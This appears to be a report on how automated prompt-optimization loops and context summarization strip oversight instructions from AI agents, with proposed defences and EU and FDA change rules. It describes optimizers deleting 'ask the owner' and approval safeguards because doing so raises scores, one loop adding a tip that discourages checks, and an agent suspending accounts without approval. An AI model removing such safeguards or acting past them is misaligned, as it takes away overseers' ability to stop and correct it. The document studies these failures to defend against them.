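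The shop's first patch, "If the customer asks for money back, choose returns", would fail this question. It fits the sample emails, but the shop's procedure sends duplicate payments to billing. Anyone on the staff could have spotted the error in a few seconds, while the loop could detect it only with a test email about a duplicate payment.

Copied examples are easier to guard against. PROCTOR requires examples to use placeholders for names and dates, reconstruct the pattern of a case in new words, and state the principle behind the correct action. An optimizer that can't state a principle has probably only memorized a case. The Teacher also looks for passages of about ten or more words that match a training case.

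### Instructions to stop, ask or defer to people

Some instructions exist to limit the agent. The shop's prompt might tell the model to leave unclear emails for a person, and an agent with more power might have to get approval before it deletes files. The loop can edit these instructions like any other part of the prompt. Since asking usually lowers the score or uses up time, the loop may remove them, as Langfuse's did when it replaced the approval step with an order not to ask for confirmation.

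No published experiment seems to have tested whether prompt optimizers drop instructions about shutting down. The closest experiment is the second half of So and colleagues' study, which used a simulated computer service. An agent had to delete old entries, and its notes sometimes included a suggested command that would also delete an entry still in use. One of the agent's four safeguards was an instruction to ask the owner first. In most runs, a program proposed deleting one safeguard at a time, and a gate compared the agent's scores with and without that safeguard.

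The agent had only three steps per task, so the safeguards reduced how many tasks it completed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 30% of the ordinary tasks with all four safeguards in place and all of them with none. For three of the models, the rule about asking the owner was the only safeguard that prevented the harm by itself. Yet a gate that required a statistically significant gain accepted the deletion of this rule in 15 of 20 proposals made while all four safeguards were in place, because deleting it really did raise the score.

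Larger tests made the problem worse. In a version where asking the owner lowered the agent's success rate by about 15 points, all six prompts stayed safe when the loop tested each patch on 20 tasks. None stayed safe when it tested on 40, because the larger batch was enough to detect the gain from deleting the rule. Testing on more cases protects well against patches that pass by luck, but it also makes the loop better at finding safeguards whose removal raises the success rate.

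Tests for harm helped, but they missed the loss of backup safeguards, because deleting one of two safeguards that prevent the same harm has almost no visible effect. In the credential experiment, a gate that checked for harm in 120 runs per prompt kept all six prompts safe with the original model, but most of them would have become unsafe if they had lost one more safeguard. With Qwen3-30B, the final prompts led to misuse in 21% of runs. Another gate removed each remaining safeguard in turn and checked that the others still worked. Its final prompts led to misuse in 4% of runs with Qwen3-30B.

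Locking the text is simpler. When the researchers froze only the rule about asking the owner, all six loops stayed safe even though they deleted the safeguards around it, and success fell by 5 points. But freezing the text does not necessarily preserve the behavior. One loop with frozen safety text added a tip elsewhere in the prompt that discouraged "extra profile/account checks".

The researchers planted these deletions, so the results don't show how often an ordinary optimizer would propose them. When a model could rewrite the prompt freely to make it cheaper, it rarely deleted a safeguard but often weakened the check inside it. Some models also ask for confirmation without being told to. In a customer-service test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash asked before all 136 changes to customer records, even after the researchers removed the sentence requiring it. A company could lose that sentence and not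 notice until it switched to a model that doesn't ask unless told to.

Long-running agents lose similar instructions when they summarize a conversation that no longer fits in their context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Benchmark scores barely changed when the researchers forced models with very large contexts to summarize earlier, so those scores would not have revealed the loss.

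*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested summaries of instructions written by a model and found that they kept the goal but lost the prohibition. In a moderation task with weakened constraints, one model still asked a manager to approve the suspension of five accounts, while another suspended all five immediately. The tests used summaries, not optimized prompts, but in both summarization and prompt optimization a model rewrites instructions under pressure to keep what helps finish the task.

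The strongest protection for a stop instruction is to keep it out of the prompt. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that may rewrite its own code and prompts. Its operator has a panic command that must halt every process at once, and the agent's founding document forbids any code, prompt or argument from delaying it. That prohibition is text, so it is only as reliable as the code that carries out the command. The agent also can't delete or demote five core principles, one of which makes the operator's power to shut it down, undo its changes or replace it final.

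### Current practice and rules on changes after approval

Systems differ in whether a person approves changes before use. GEPA returns a prompt, and the user decides whether to install it. Langfuse's staff read the edits from their optimization loop and kept only some. ACE can add lessons during use without human approval, PROCTOR applies patches that pass its checks, and Ouroboros has several models review each change to its code. None of the developers reports a measured comparison of human and automatic approval.

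The law limits how freely providers of some products can change a prompt. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to show that they meet its requirements before release. Providers must repeat this assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that they didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

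The definition doesn't mention prompts or weights, so whether a patch counts depends on its effect. A patch that fixes the output format probably wouldn't count, but one that stopped a hiring tool from referring doubtful cases to a person might well count, because the Act also requires that people be able to oversee such systems and stop them.

Under the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. A company whose model rewrites its own prompt might use this exception by specifying which parts of the prompt the model may edit and which tests each edit must pass. The duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

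The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI software in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will test and introduce them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The guidance calls for specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, so a plan to accept any prompt with a higher score would probably be too vague.

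Under both sets of rules, people make their decision before the loop starts. Regulators approve a range of changes and a way to test them, and any change outside that range goes back for review. Neither set would apply to the shop's email sorter, but its owner could use the same approach.

### Which edits need a person

Tests are enough for edits that affect only how well the model does a task with a reliable answer key, such as rewording a request, reordering steps or correcting the output format. People are poor judges of these edits, since similar instructions got very different scores in OPRO. If an edit turns out badly, the rerun will usually reveal it, and the company can restore the old prompt.

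Most edits to the prompt are harmless, and a person who has approved forty in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. In Wahi's 100-case run, none of the gates stopped anything.

A person should approve a patch that deletes a rule an expert wrote, because the test cases may not cover that rule. A person should also approve a patch that adds a policy, such as the exemption for satire in Promptbreeder's hate-speech prompt, because a test can only measure whether the policy agrees with past labels. If only a judge model has scored a patch, a person should read some of the outputs, since the optimizer may have learned the judge's preferences.

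Changes to labels, scoring code and the agent's permissions deserve the closest review, because every later decision by the loop depends on them. The loop shouldn't be able to edit instructions that tell the agent to stop or ask, and the company should still test that the agent obeys them after every accepted patch and every change of model.

The shop could let its optimization loop reword the folder descriptions overnight without approval. The owner would decide where refunds for duplicate payments go, and only the owner could remove the line about legal threats.
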